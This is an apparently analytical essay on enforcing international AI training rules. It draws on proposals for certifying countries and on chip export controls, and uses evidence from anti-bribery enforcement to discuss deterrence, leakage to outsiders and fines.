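Airlines and shipping companies depend on access to other countries, so those countries can penalize them by restricting it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines. If American regulators conclude that a government falls short, they can keep its airlines out of the United States. Ships from a country that fails its international audit can face long inspections or lose access to foreign ports. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It banned members from trading those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined.

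| Regime | What a country risks by staying out or failing |
|---|---|
| Anti-Bribery Convention | Nothing, though foreign prosecutors may pursue some of its companies |
| FATF | Slower and more expensive banking |
| Civil aviation | Its airlines' access to foreign airports |
| Shipping | Its ships' access to foreign ports |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade with members in the restricted chemicals |

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues in support of such penalties, as evidence that treaties work better with a trade component. The study only partly supports this. It found that treaties *about* trade and finance usually achieved their aims, that most others did not, and that enforcement mechanisms might help those others. It doesn't show that adding a trade penalty to a safety treaty makes the treaty work.

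### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want to apply the same method to AI. Their proposal, which no government has adopted, would create an International AI Organization to certify countries. An individual developer could not get a certificate of its own, so its access to foreign markets would depend on how well its government regulated AI. The system would develop in stages:

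1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. The organisation sets minimum standards. For example, a country might have to license the training of models above 10²⁴ calculations, the developers that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether each country has passed the necessary laws and can enforce them.
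4. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country.
5. Members also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
6. Optionally, a country has to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate.

Governments would normally prefer to leave the punishment of an outsider to others. The last step changes that incentive, because a government that keeps trading with the outsider could lose its own access to members' markets. Members could avoid enforcing the rules only by agreeing to change them.

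However, the departure of one large market could undo this. In an invented example, country B earns $5 billion a year from hosting restricted AI work and would lose $8 billion a year if all its customers shut it out. If members buy 75 percent of B's exports, staying out costs it $6 billion, so B should join. If a member that buys 25 percent of them leaves, the cost falls to $4 billion and B does better outside. Other countries in B's position would make the same calculation. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets might set off such a cascade.

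The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used a forbidden model. Certifiers handle a similar problem with timber by tracking the wood through every owner. AI would be harder to track because copying a model leaves no gap in the original owner's stock. The ban would probably work well against a chatbot sold openly under its developer's name, but badly against a model built into another company's software. The export ban looks more practical, since chips are physical goods that few companies make.

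The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a host government could take a developer's project outside the agreement by making it a military one. The proposal leaves inspecting developers to national regulators, to keep secrets from foreign officials. This makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, but a government helping a developer cheat would control most of what the certifiers saw.

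Trade law is a smaller obstacle. A member might have to show the World Trade Organization (WTO) that its ban had an important purpose, contributed to it and restricted trade no more than necessary. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on an agreed international standard would probably pass, and the rules also have an exception for national security. A country that lost could delay the result by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019.

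Founding the organisation may be harder than defending it. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, warns that people who model their plans on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much has changed. Governments now tend to expand existing institutions, and the United States tends to prefer non-binding agreements. Trager and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting that a small group of countries could start without a treaty.

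### What a host country needs from others

Suppose that country B, which has cheap electricity but no AI industry, invites a developer to do training that the members of an agreement forbid. The table shows what B would still need from abroad. It assumes that members have passed laws to withhold these things, which they have not.

| What B needs | Who would have to withhold it | How B might manage |
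|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mainly the United States, Taiwan and South Korea | Smuggling, chips already in the country, or Chinese chips |
| Staff | The countries where researchers live, above all the United States, China, Britain and EU states | Very high pay, or researchers from non-members |
| Capital | The United States, Europe, the Gulf states and other large investors | Its own state funds |
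| Customers | The United States, the EU and most other large markets | Sales to non-members, or using the model itself |

Chips are the best target because so few governments have to agree. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories make nearly all of the main processing parts of AI chips. Inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories. Cutting off customers would require dozens of governments to close their markets, and the threat would not deter a state outside the agreement that wants the model for its own army.

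Restrictions on staff could hurt B badly, since Scher puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at only 1,000 to 2,000 people. He suggests borrowing from governments' methods for stopping intelligence officers from defecting. But those officers accepted the restrictions when they took the job, which most AI researchers have not done, and a democracy that refused to let researchers emigrate would be doing what it condemns in other countries. A ban on working for listed projects, like the existing American rule on helping to make chips in China, would be easier to defend.

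Restricting access to capital is the least effective way to put pressure on a rich host state. A Gulf state could pay for a data centre out of its oil revenue, whereas a poorer country would need foreign investors and might give up if a FATF-style listing scared them off.

Since B could keep using any chips it already had, an embargo is much more useful before the data centre opens, when a government might still decide the project isn't worth it.

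### What members could offer a host country

Penalties may not be necessary if B mainly wants the investment. A data centre used to answer users' questions brings construction work, tax revenue and prestige, just as one used to train forbidden models does. Members could offer B plenty of chips on condition that it used them only for permitted work.

Inspectors would need a way to check this. Scher discusses dividing the chips into groups of, say, 64 and allowing only slow connections between the groups. Chips that answer questions exchange little data with other groups, but a large training run needs constant exchanges. He cautions that the method is at an early stage and might fail if developers get better at training over slow connections.

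Members could also offer cheap access to their best models, or help with regulation. Under the certification proposal, the international organisation would inspect developers for countries that can't afford their own experts. Scher compares this general kind of bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear power.

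B would have good reason to doubt these promises. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to cut off customers worldwide within hours, including in friendly countries. A government that gave up its own project in return for access to American models would want to know that this couldn't happen again. Members could reassure it by guaranteeing supply from several countries, or by placing some of the computing power in B. But chips in B are hard to take back if B breaks the agreement, so B would prefer them, while the members would prefer to provide access over the internet, which is easy to cut off.

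Generous offers could also encourage blackmail. If members pay B to cancel a dangerous project, country C may announce one of its own. It would be safer to offer the same benefits to every country that meets the standard, including those that never threatened anyone. That would cost more, but it would give countries with no AI industry a reason to join early.

Host countries already have competing offers from China and the United States, neither of which depends on limiting dangerous training. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, and access for 30 countries to an AI weather-warning system. The United States offers partnerships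 among market economies.

### A major power that makes its own chips

A large country with its own chips, researchers, money and customers would need very little from the members of an agreement. No country is quite in that position yet, because American companies have relied on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and China's own AI chips aren't as good.

How far behind China is matters a great deal, but the evidence is poor. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence. He took this as a sign that China was trying to build its own supply, but it could also mean that Chinese chips are already good enough for many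 jobs. His government runs the export controls, so he has a reason to present them as a success.

Members' leverage over China would shrink as Chinese factories got better at making chips. An agreement that relied on withholding chips would therefore have to persuade China to join while it still wanted foreign chips. Yet every refusal to sell gives China another reason to make its own. Restricting chip-making machines as well would only delay the loss of leverage.

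Closing markets to Chinese developers would not do much either, because they give many models away and would lose little revenue on those. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts total downloads of China's open models at more than 10 billion.

The United States would be at least as hard to pressure if it refused to join. Taiwan could withhold chips, but it depends on American military support and would be very unlikely to try.

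### American and Chinese positions

Of the two, the United States currently opposes global rules more openly. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global governance framework at a summit in Washington in June 2026 and said governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity.

President Trump repeated the point in front of Xi Jinping on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on notes by White House reporters, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because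 only the first version would rule out strict American laws too. In both versions, he said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management.

China, by contrast, publicly supports global governance of AI. In his July speech, Xi called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", with an important role for the United Nations. He also wanted AI to stay under human control. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

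The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the organization's aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The published aims include neither inspections nor limits on training.

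China has therefore supported global rules in general without accepting any that would bind its own developers. Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. The same complaint would apply to a plan that denied chips to uncertified countries. A UN system could be weak against both China and the United States, since each can veto Security Council action.

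In private the two governments have moved a little closer. They held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. That agreement covers military use of AI and does not limit what developers can train. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

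### What supporters of a ban say about holdouts

People who want to ban superintelligence have had to think about holdouts more than most, because their plan fails if one country goes ahead. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly argues that no government would refuse if it understood the danger. According to the page, nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so building one would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. The page adds that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die.

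The argument depends on leaders becoming almost certain of disaster. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* admits that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The book considers those odds badly wrong, but many governments and developers currently believe in odds much closer to these than to near-certain disaster, and a treaty has to work given what leaders believe.

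North Korea is also an awkward example, because it built nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions and has only refrained from using them. According to the book, building superintelligence would itself be the catastrophe.

If persuasion doesn't work on a government, Scher would start with export controls on chips and knowledge, then add sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, treating the country much as the UN treats North Korea. The last resort would be to destroy its AI infrastructure. He cites Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also accepts military force, and says members should announce the threat clearly in advance so nobody miscalculates.

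Scher acknowledges that there isn't enough political will, that small data centres would be hard to find, and that nobody knows how to verify a ban on research. Delay would make all of this worse, because chips would spread and AI systems might replace the human researchers whom inspectors could interview.

The threat of force is also much weaker against the holdouts that matter most, China and the United States, because both have nuclear weapons. Iran had none when its enemies bombed it, but an attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a war that killed millions of people. A coalition could plausibly threaten a small host country that had ignored every other penalty, but it would need the consent of both large powers to stop developers in those two countries.

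## Whether enforcement deters

Short of military force, the penalties for ignoring an AI rule are fines, lost sales and perhaps prison for a developer's executives. These penalties prevent dangerous work only if developers consider them before starting. Nobody has data on that for AI yet, but studies of bribery enforcement suggest that companies do respond to it. Some of the business they give up, and some of the bribery, appears to pass to competitors that anti-bribery rules don't cover.

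### Why bribery is hard to measure

The people who know about a bribe usually keep quiet, so researchers have to count prosecutions or ask companies. Counting prosecutions makes countries with strict enforcement look more corrupt. If Norway hired twice as many investigators, it would probably uncover more bribes by Norwegian companies even if those companies were paying fewer.

Surveys have the opposite problem, because enforcement makes companies less willing to admit to bribery. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, found this among foreign companies in Vietnam. In 2010 the Working Group on Bribery began Phase 3 of its reviews, which looked at whether countries enforced their laws. The share of companies from Convention countries that declined to answer a direct question about bribes rose from about 26 percent before Phase 3 to 33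 percent afterwards. Anyone who looked only at the answers might have mistaken this caution for a fall in bribery.

The first countries to join the Convention were mostly rich democracies, whose companies may bribe less for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The better studies therefore compare changes in bribery, rather than levels, between these companies and those from other countries.

### A survey that protects the people who answer

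Jensen and Malesky used a list experiment, which lets companies report bribery without revealing which of them paid bribes. They put it in a yearly survey of foreign companies in Vietnam and analysed about 10,000 responses from seven rounds.

The survey split companies at random into two groups. The first group saw a list of three harmless ways to speed up their registration: following the instructions on a website, hiring a local law or consulting firm, and looking for a partner that had already registered. The second group saw the same list plus "Paid informal charge to expedite procedures". Each company said only how many of the things on its list it had done. The average was 1.629 in the first group and 1.882 in the second. Because the groups were random, the difference of 0.253 means that about 25 percent of companies had paid a bribe.

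The next table uses the same method to compare companies that registered before and after Phase 3 began.

| Home country | Paid a bribe, registered before 2010 | Paid a bribe, registered from 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the Convention | 30 percent | 22 percent | −8 points |
| Outside the Convention | 21 percent | 27 percent | +6 points |

The two groups moved apart by 14 percentage points. In Jensen and Malesky's preferred model, which adjusts for industry, company size and similar differences, the figure is 19.3 points. But 14.4 of those points come from the increase in bribery by companies from non-Convention countries. Bribery by companies from Convention countries fell by only about 5 points.

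Home-country enforcement seems to have reduced bribery. Among companies from Convention countries that had recently investigated or punished foreign bribery, the share paying bribes fell by about 8 percentage points. The share hardly changed among companies from Convention countries that had done neither. The 22.5-point figure in the paper's conclusion is the change relative to companies from countries outside the Convention.

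Unlike outsiders, companies in this last group did not bribe more, and Jensen and Malesky think this was because the companies feared for their reputations. They point out that Japanese and South Korean companies improved by 21 points relative to Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, although Japan and South Korea did almost nothing to enforce their laws. Another possible explanation is fear of American prosecutors, with whom JGC, a Japanese company, settled in 2011.

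The survey has a gap that could make the Convention look more effective than it was. Companies often bribe through a local consultant, and hiring one was among the harmless items on both lists. A company that stopped paying officials directly but let its consultant pay them would count as having stopped bribing. The main result also concerns payments for registration, which are usually much smaller than bribes for a power station. Jensen and Malesky found no robust evidence of a fall in kickbacks on government contracts.

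### Investment after American enforcement increased

*Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) studies investment instead of bribes. American authorities brought almost no FCPA cases against foreign companies before 2005 but many afterwards. If companies took the threat seriously, they should have become more careful about investing in very corrupt countries.

Direct investment from OECD countries in places with a high risk of corruption fell modestly, by about 2.9 percent. American companies did not cut back more than companies from other OECD countries, which weakens the complaint that the FCPA mainly hurts American exporters. The fall was about the same whether or not a company's home country enforced its own bribery law, so American enforcement probably explains much of it.

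Because many other things changed around 2005, including accounting rules, Christensen and colleagues also compared companies from the same home countries. Foreign companies with an American stock listing or a reported American business cut their capital spending in very corrupt countries by about 16 percent more than companies without either. This is some of the best evidence that a jurisdictional hook affects what companies do abroad.

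Companies also took more precautions. Buyers covered by the FCPA spent about 43 days longer examining companies they wanted to acquire in very corrupt countries. Companies already operating in such countries reported fewer weaknesses in their accounting controls.

Investment is an indirect measure of bribery, though. A company that stays out of Angola can't bribe Angolan officials, but it may never have intended to. Some of the fall in investment probably came from honest companies avoiding the legal risk or the cost of stricter controls, and the host countries lost that investment too.

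The effect may also depend on how corrupt the host country is. Crippa, in *Do corporate regulations deter or stimulate investment?* (2025), examined 3,871 companies between 2006 and 2011. Those covered by anti-bribery rules were 27 percent more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt countries, but 52 percent less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. One possible reason is that a company can refuse a demand for a bribe more convincingly when paying could send its managers to prison, which helps where officials will still deal with companies that don't pay.

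### How companies responded to the UK Bribery Act

Britain's 2010 law let researchers again compare companies that a rule covered with companies it did not. Zeume's *Bribes and Firm Value* (2016) found that British companies operating in very corrupt countries lost market value around the time the law passed, while their non-British competitors there gained. Investors apparently expected British companies to lose business because of the law, some of it to rivals. The British companies' sales in corrupt regions did then grow 12 percentage points more slowly than their competitors'.

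*The impact of foreign laws on US firms* (Sanseverino, 2024) compared American companies whose British operations brought them under the Act with American companies that had no such operations. In an earlier version of the research, Sanseverino found that the companies under the Act reduced their business in very corrupt countries relative to the others. British law therefore changed how American companies behaved in third countries, even though the FCPA already covered many of these companies.

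According to Sanseverino's dissertation, the companies that reduced their business in *Britain* after the Act had also done relatively large amounts of business in corrupt countries beforehand. Some of them may have chosen to give up the British connection and keep the risky business, though the finding doesn't prove that motive. An AI law based on sales or local offices could likewise lead the developers it was most meant to restrain to pull back from the country that passed it.

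### Moving money out of reach

People can also respond to enforcement by hiding their money. In *American Economic Coercion and Elite Re-Globalization*, Crippa and Kalyanpur (2025) studied what happened after the United States brought its first FCPA case about bribes in a particular country. They used leaked records, including the Panama Papers, on nearly 275,000 offshore companies set up between 1980 and 2017. They built a comparison from other countries to estimate what would have happened without the case.

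The number of offshore transactions from the country more than doubled. The additional money tended to go to havens that were outside the Anti-Bribery Convention or had no earlier FCPA case, where American investigators could expect less help. Wealthy people had some reason to worry, since American authorities typically brought another case in the same country within about three and a half years.

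The records come from leaks, so they cover only some of the firms that set up offshore companies. They also count transactions, not the amount of money. A corruption boom might both prompt an American case and give people more money to hide, and the comparison with other countries may not fully rule this out. Even so, the results suggest that a prosecution can make the next one harder. The owners of an AI developer could likewise move its money out of reach before a court imposed a fine.

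### Whether the Convention moved bribery to outsiders

Jensen and Malesky had not expected bribery by outsiders to rise, and they could explain it in several ways. Bribery might have increased throughout Vietnam after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2007. Officials might have demanded more from outsiders to replace the bribes they no longer got from others. Or the Convention might have driven some companies away and left more profit for companies willing to bribe.

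How well the Convention worked depends on which explanation is right. If bribery was rising everywhere, the treaty stopped companies from Convention countries from bribing more too, and the full 19.3 points count as its success. If the Convention caused the whole increase among outsiders, it reduced bribery in one group and raised it in the other. Companies from Convention countries made up 59 percent of foreign investors in the survey, so the unadjusted percentages would then imply that total bribery fell by about 2 points, while the adjusted model would imply that it rose by about 3.

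*“Leakage” in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) develops the leakage explanation in a formal model. In the model, companies decide whether to enter a foreign market, and each one makes less profit as more of them enter. A company can try to enter honestly or pay a bribe that guarantees access. An anti-bribery treaty makes bribery more expensive for the companies it covers, so some of them stay away. This makes the market more profitable for everyone else, including outsiders who can bribe without fear of the treaty.

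Some invented numbers show how this works. They leave out honest entry to keep the example short.

1. Companies in a market share profits of $120 million equally, and each must pay $25 million in bribes to enter. Four companies from treaty countries are there, earning $30 million each before the bribe. A fifth would earn $24 million, less than the bribe, so it stays out.
2. Enforcement adds an expected penalty of $10 million for companies from treaty countries. Bribery now costs each of them $35 million, more than the $30 million they earn, so one leaves.
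3. An outsider still pays only $25 million. It takes the empty place, and profits return to $30 million each.
4. The same thing happens again until outsiders have replaced all four companies. The market has as many bribe payers as before.

The result changes if only two outsiders can do the work. Once both have entered, only one company from a treaty country can stay, because a second would reduce each company's earnings from $40 million to $30 million, too little for it to stay. Enforcement therefore reduces the number of bribe payers from four to three. The amount of bribery the treaty prevents depends on how many capable competitors it leaves out.

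Chapman and colleagues tested the model with more rounds of the Vietnamese survey. As Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* explains, they had answers from more than 1,500 foreign investors a year between 2010 and 2017. They checked several things that ought to be true if the model was right:

- After Phase 3 began, companies from countries that enforced the Convention made up a smaller share of new investors in Vietnam. Companies from outsiders and weak enforcers made up a larger one.
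- More productive companies bribed less. In the model, companies that would lose a fair contest have the most to gain from a bribe.
- Companies from countries that enforced the Convention were more likely to pass their bribes through local subcontractors. Outsiders had less reason to hide theirs.

The last finding makes the gap in the list experiment more serious, because some of the apparent fall in bribery could have been a switch to subcontractors.

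These tests support the model but don't establish how much bribery shifted to companies outside the Convention. Chapman and colleagues had no direct measure of how strongly companies competed, and all their data came from Vietnam, where companies from inside and outside the Convention compete a great deal. The Duke summary's claim that the increase among outsiders cancelled out the reduction is too confident, since Jensen and Malesky themselves call the overall effect on global bribery "an open question".

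### A worldwide test of leakage

Crippa and colleagues looked for leakage worldwide in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (2026). They collected 1,445 alleged or proven cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. To avoid making strict countries look corrupt, they used only the 658 cases that came to light outside the company's home country.

After countries entered Phase 3, bribery by their companies fell relative to bribery by companies from elsewhere. Six years later, the difference had grown by about one case per country a year, or 135 percent of the 0.74 cases these countries had averaged before. Companies can't cut their bribery by more than 100 percent, so some of the change must have come from an increase in bribery by companies from elsewhere.

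Crippa and colleagues then separated the two effects by looking at competition. Two countries compete strongly in a third if they export similar goods and one of them supplies a large share of the third country's imports. In the Philippines, for example, Italy faces more competition from China than from Germany because China sells much more there. Where companies subject to enforcement had few rivals that were not, those rivals had little to gain from the companies' retreat, so Crippa and colleagues treated the whole effect as compliance. They assumed that compliance was the same everywhere and counted anything beyond it as leakage.

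| Competition with outsiders | Change in the gap, cases per country pair a year | Part due to compliance | Part due to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0007 | 0.0007 fewer bribes | None |
| Medium | 0.0010 | 0.0007 fewer bribes | 0.0003 more bribes |
| High | 0.0020 | 0.0007 fewer bribes | 0.0013 more bribes |

The numbers are tiny because most pairs of countries have no known case in a given year. Where competition was strongest, outsiders paid almost two additional bribes for each one that enforcement prevented.

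The assumption that compliance was equal everywhere is the weakest part of this calculation. Companies in highly competitive markets may already have been paying more bribes, and so had more to cut. Some of the leakage in the table would then be compliance. Crippa and colleagues adjusted for trade and the size of each economy, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The estimates are also averages for pairs of countries, so they don't show whether bribery rose or fell worldwide.

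Christensen and colleagues found less replacement. Some non-OECD countries increased their investment in very corrupt places after 2005, but by less than OECD companies withdrew. Both studies can be right, because they cover different periods and a company can win a contract with a bribe without investing in the country. Some leakage is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

### AI rules that cover only some developers

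An AI rule that covered only some developers could also help the rest. If American developers stopped a profitable kind of training, a developer elsewhere could expect more customers for the models it produces and could more easily hire researchers who know how to do it. Judging by the invented market, the number of capable outsiders probably matters most. If the rule covers every developer able to do the training, nobody can take over at first, but more outsiders become capable as the training gets cheaper.

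Leakage would probably be worst between developers that compete directly, such as American and Chinese ones. A rule that only the United States enforced would give Chinese developers a stronger reason to do the forbidden work. If both countries enforced it, the developers it didn't reach would be weaker and have fewer chips.

Covered developers might also copy the companies that bribed through subcontractors. A Californian developer could pay an independent laboratory in a permissive jurisdiction to do a forbidden training run, then license the finished model. Lawmakers could prevent this by making it an offence to knowingly commission or buy such a model. Under the FCPA's rule, a developer would count as knowing if it was aware of a high probability that the model came from a forbidden run.

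Weaker AI developers depend on stronger ones in a way that companies bribing officials don't depend on their rivals, and this could reduce leakage. They learn by reading the stronger developers' research, using their open-weight models and training on their models' answers. If the leaders stopped a line of research, others might make slower progress on it too.

But leakage would do more harm in AI, because a single outsider could complete the training run that everyone else has given up. Duke's summary recommends that governments design treaties to include as many relevant parties as possible, and this matters even more for AI.

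### When moving pays

For a single developer, the decision to move can be written as a sum. Call the gain from escaping the rule *G*, the cost of moving *C*, the profit lost with the old market *M*, the fine *F* and the chance of having to pay it *p*. Moving pays when

G > C + M + pF

Suppose, for illustration, that the gain is $5 billion, moving costs $1 billion and the chance of punishment is 20 percent. If the developer loses no customers, the expected fine has to exceed $4 billion to deter it, so the fine itself has to exceed $20 billion.

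Real fines are much smaller. According to Brewster, the Goldman Sachs settlement, which five governments shared, was $3.9 billion. With a 20 percent chance of being imposed, a fine of that size adds $0.78 billion to the expected cost of moving. The other $3.22 billion has to come from lost market access. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Fine needed if the developer keeps its market | Lost profit needed with a $3.9 billion fine |
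|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $3.22 billion |
| Chance of punishment is 50 percent | $8 billion | $2.05 billion |
| Chance of punishment is 5 percent | $80 billion | $3.81 billion |
| Moving costs $3 billion | $10 billion | $1.22 billion |
| Gain is $2 billion | $5 billion | $0.22 billion |
| Gain is $20 billion | $95 billion | $18.22 billion |

Deterrence depends most on the size of the expected gain. A fine like Goldman's nearly deters a developer that expects to gain $2 billion, but does little to deter one that expects $20 billion. A developer that hopes to be first to build superintelligence might expect far more. The EU AI Act limits fines to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, so a developer would need revenue of about $667 billion before its fine could reach $20 billion.

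The table also assumes that the developer is certain to lose its market. If country A closes its market only to developers it catches, the loss has the same 20 percent chance as the fine. To deter the developer, the lost profit would then have to exceed $16.1 billion instead of $3.22 billion. Country A could make the loss more certain by requiring every developer to prove, before it sells anything, that it has followed the training rule. A developer without that proof would lose the market even if no prosecutor found the forbidden run.

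Delay weakens a fine further. If the developer discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $3.9 billion fine due in eight years is equivalent to one of about $1.8 billion today.

Deterrence also depends on how likely a developer thinks punishment is. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (2026) reports on a bribery experiment with participants from several countries. GI ACE, a research programme on corruption, says the results suggest that enforcing such laws abroad can work, but only if authorities publicise their cases widely. People in an experiment don't risk prison or a billion-dollar contract, so the result is only suggestive for large companies. Still, if a government kept its AI cases secret for security reasons, they would lose much of their value as a warning.

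The calculation leaves out prison, which could deter executives who would be willing to let their company pay a penalty. It also assumes that the developer carefully weighs financial gains and losses, although its founders may care more about beating their rivals than about money.

### The limits of punishment after the fact

Siemens paid bribes in many countries for years. An enforcement case that begins partway through such a scheme can still prevent later bribes, and it warns other companies. The harm already done is serious, but governments can cancel a corrupt contract or recover some of the money.

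An AI disaster might happen only once. If a model helped someone start a deadly pandemic, a fine would not undo the deaths, and any caution it prompted in other developers would come too late to prevent them.

A company also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a training run has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and the developer is worth $300 billion. Even if courts always punish it and take everything, its expected loss is 1 percent of $300 billion, or $3 billion. If it expects to gain $5 billion from the run, it profits by going ahead, even though the expected damage to society is $100 billion. Larger fines would not help, because the company would already have lost everything.

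Insurance could make up part of the difference, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. The threat of prison gives executives something else to lose, but it won't deter those who believe their model is safe, and most developers probably do.

Punishment can still help if it comes before a disaster. Many developers could break a reporting or testing duty several times, so each prosecution could discourage later offences, much as it does for bribery.

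### Duties that apply before training begins

Bribery law already imposes some preventive duties, such as the FCPA's accounting rules. Christensen and colleagues report that since 2005 American authorities have won more cases against listed companies under these rules than under the ban on bribery. Their evidence on acquisitions and accounting controls suggests that companies changed their procedures in response, though it can't show how many bribes this prevented.

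For AI, governments could require something from the developer before training starts. The options differ mainly in what happens if the developer keeps quiet.

| Approach | What happens if the developer keeps quiet | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notify officials about the riskiest models | Training continues until someone finds out | Law in force in the EU, for models offered there |
| Get approval for each large run | Training continues unless inspectors notice the chips in use | Proposal by Scher and colleagues |
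| Pass inspections to keep a chip licence | The licence runs out and the developer can't buy more chips | Illustration |
| Punish the developer after a disaster | Officials learn of the run when the harm occurs | General criminal and civil law may apply |

A duty to notify is the easiest to introduce, but it depends on developers being honest. Requiring approval gives officials a chance to stop a run, provided they can also find developers that never ask. Their chance of doing so depends on how long training takes. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 2 percent chance of noticing an unauthorised run on any given day. They would have an 87 percent chance of catching a 100-day run before it ends, but only a 33 percent chance of catching a 20-day run. Faster training would therefore make a ban harder to enforce.

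Preventive duties also burden developers that do nothing wrong. If approval took 43 days, the same as the extra time buyers spent on checks under the FCPA, a developer could lose much of its lead over a competitor. Officials would also reject some safe projects. Governments could limit these burdens by requiring approval only for the largest training runs and setting a deadline for their decisions.

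These duties are less effective against a developer that has already moved. Once its chips are in country B, country A can only threaten to punish the developer and close its own market to it.
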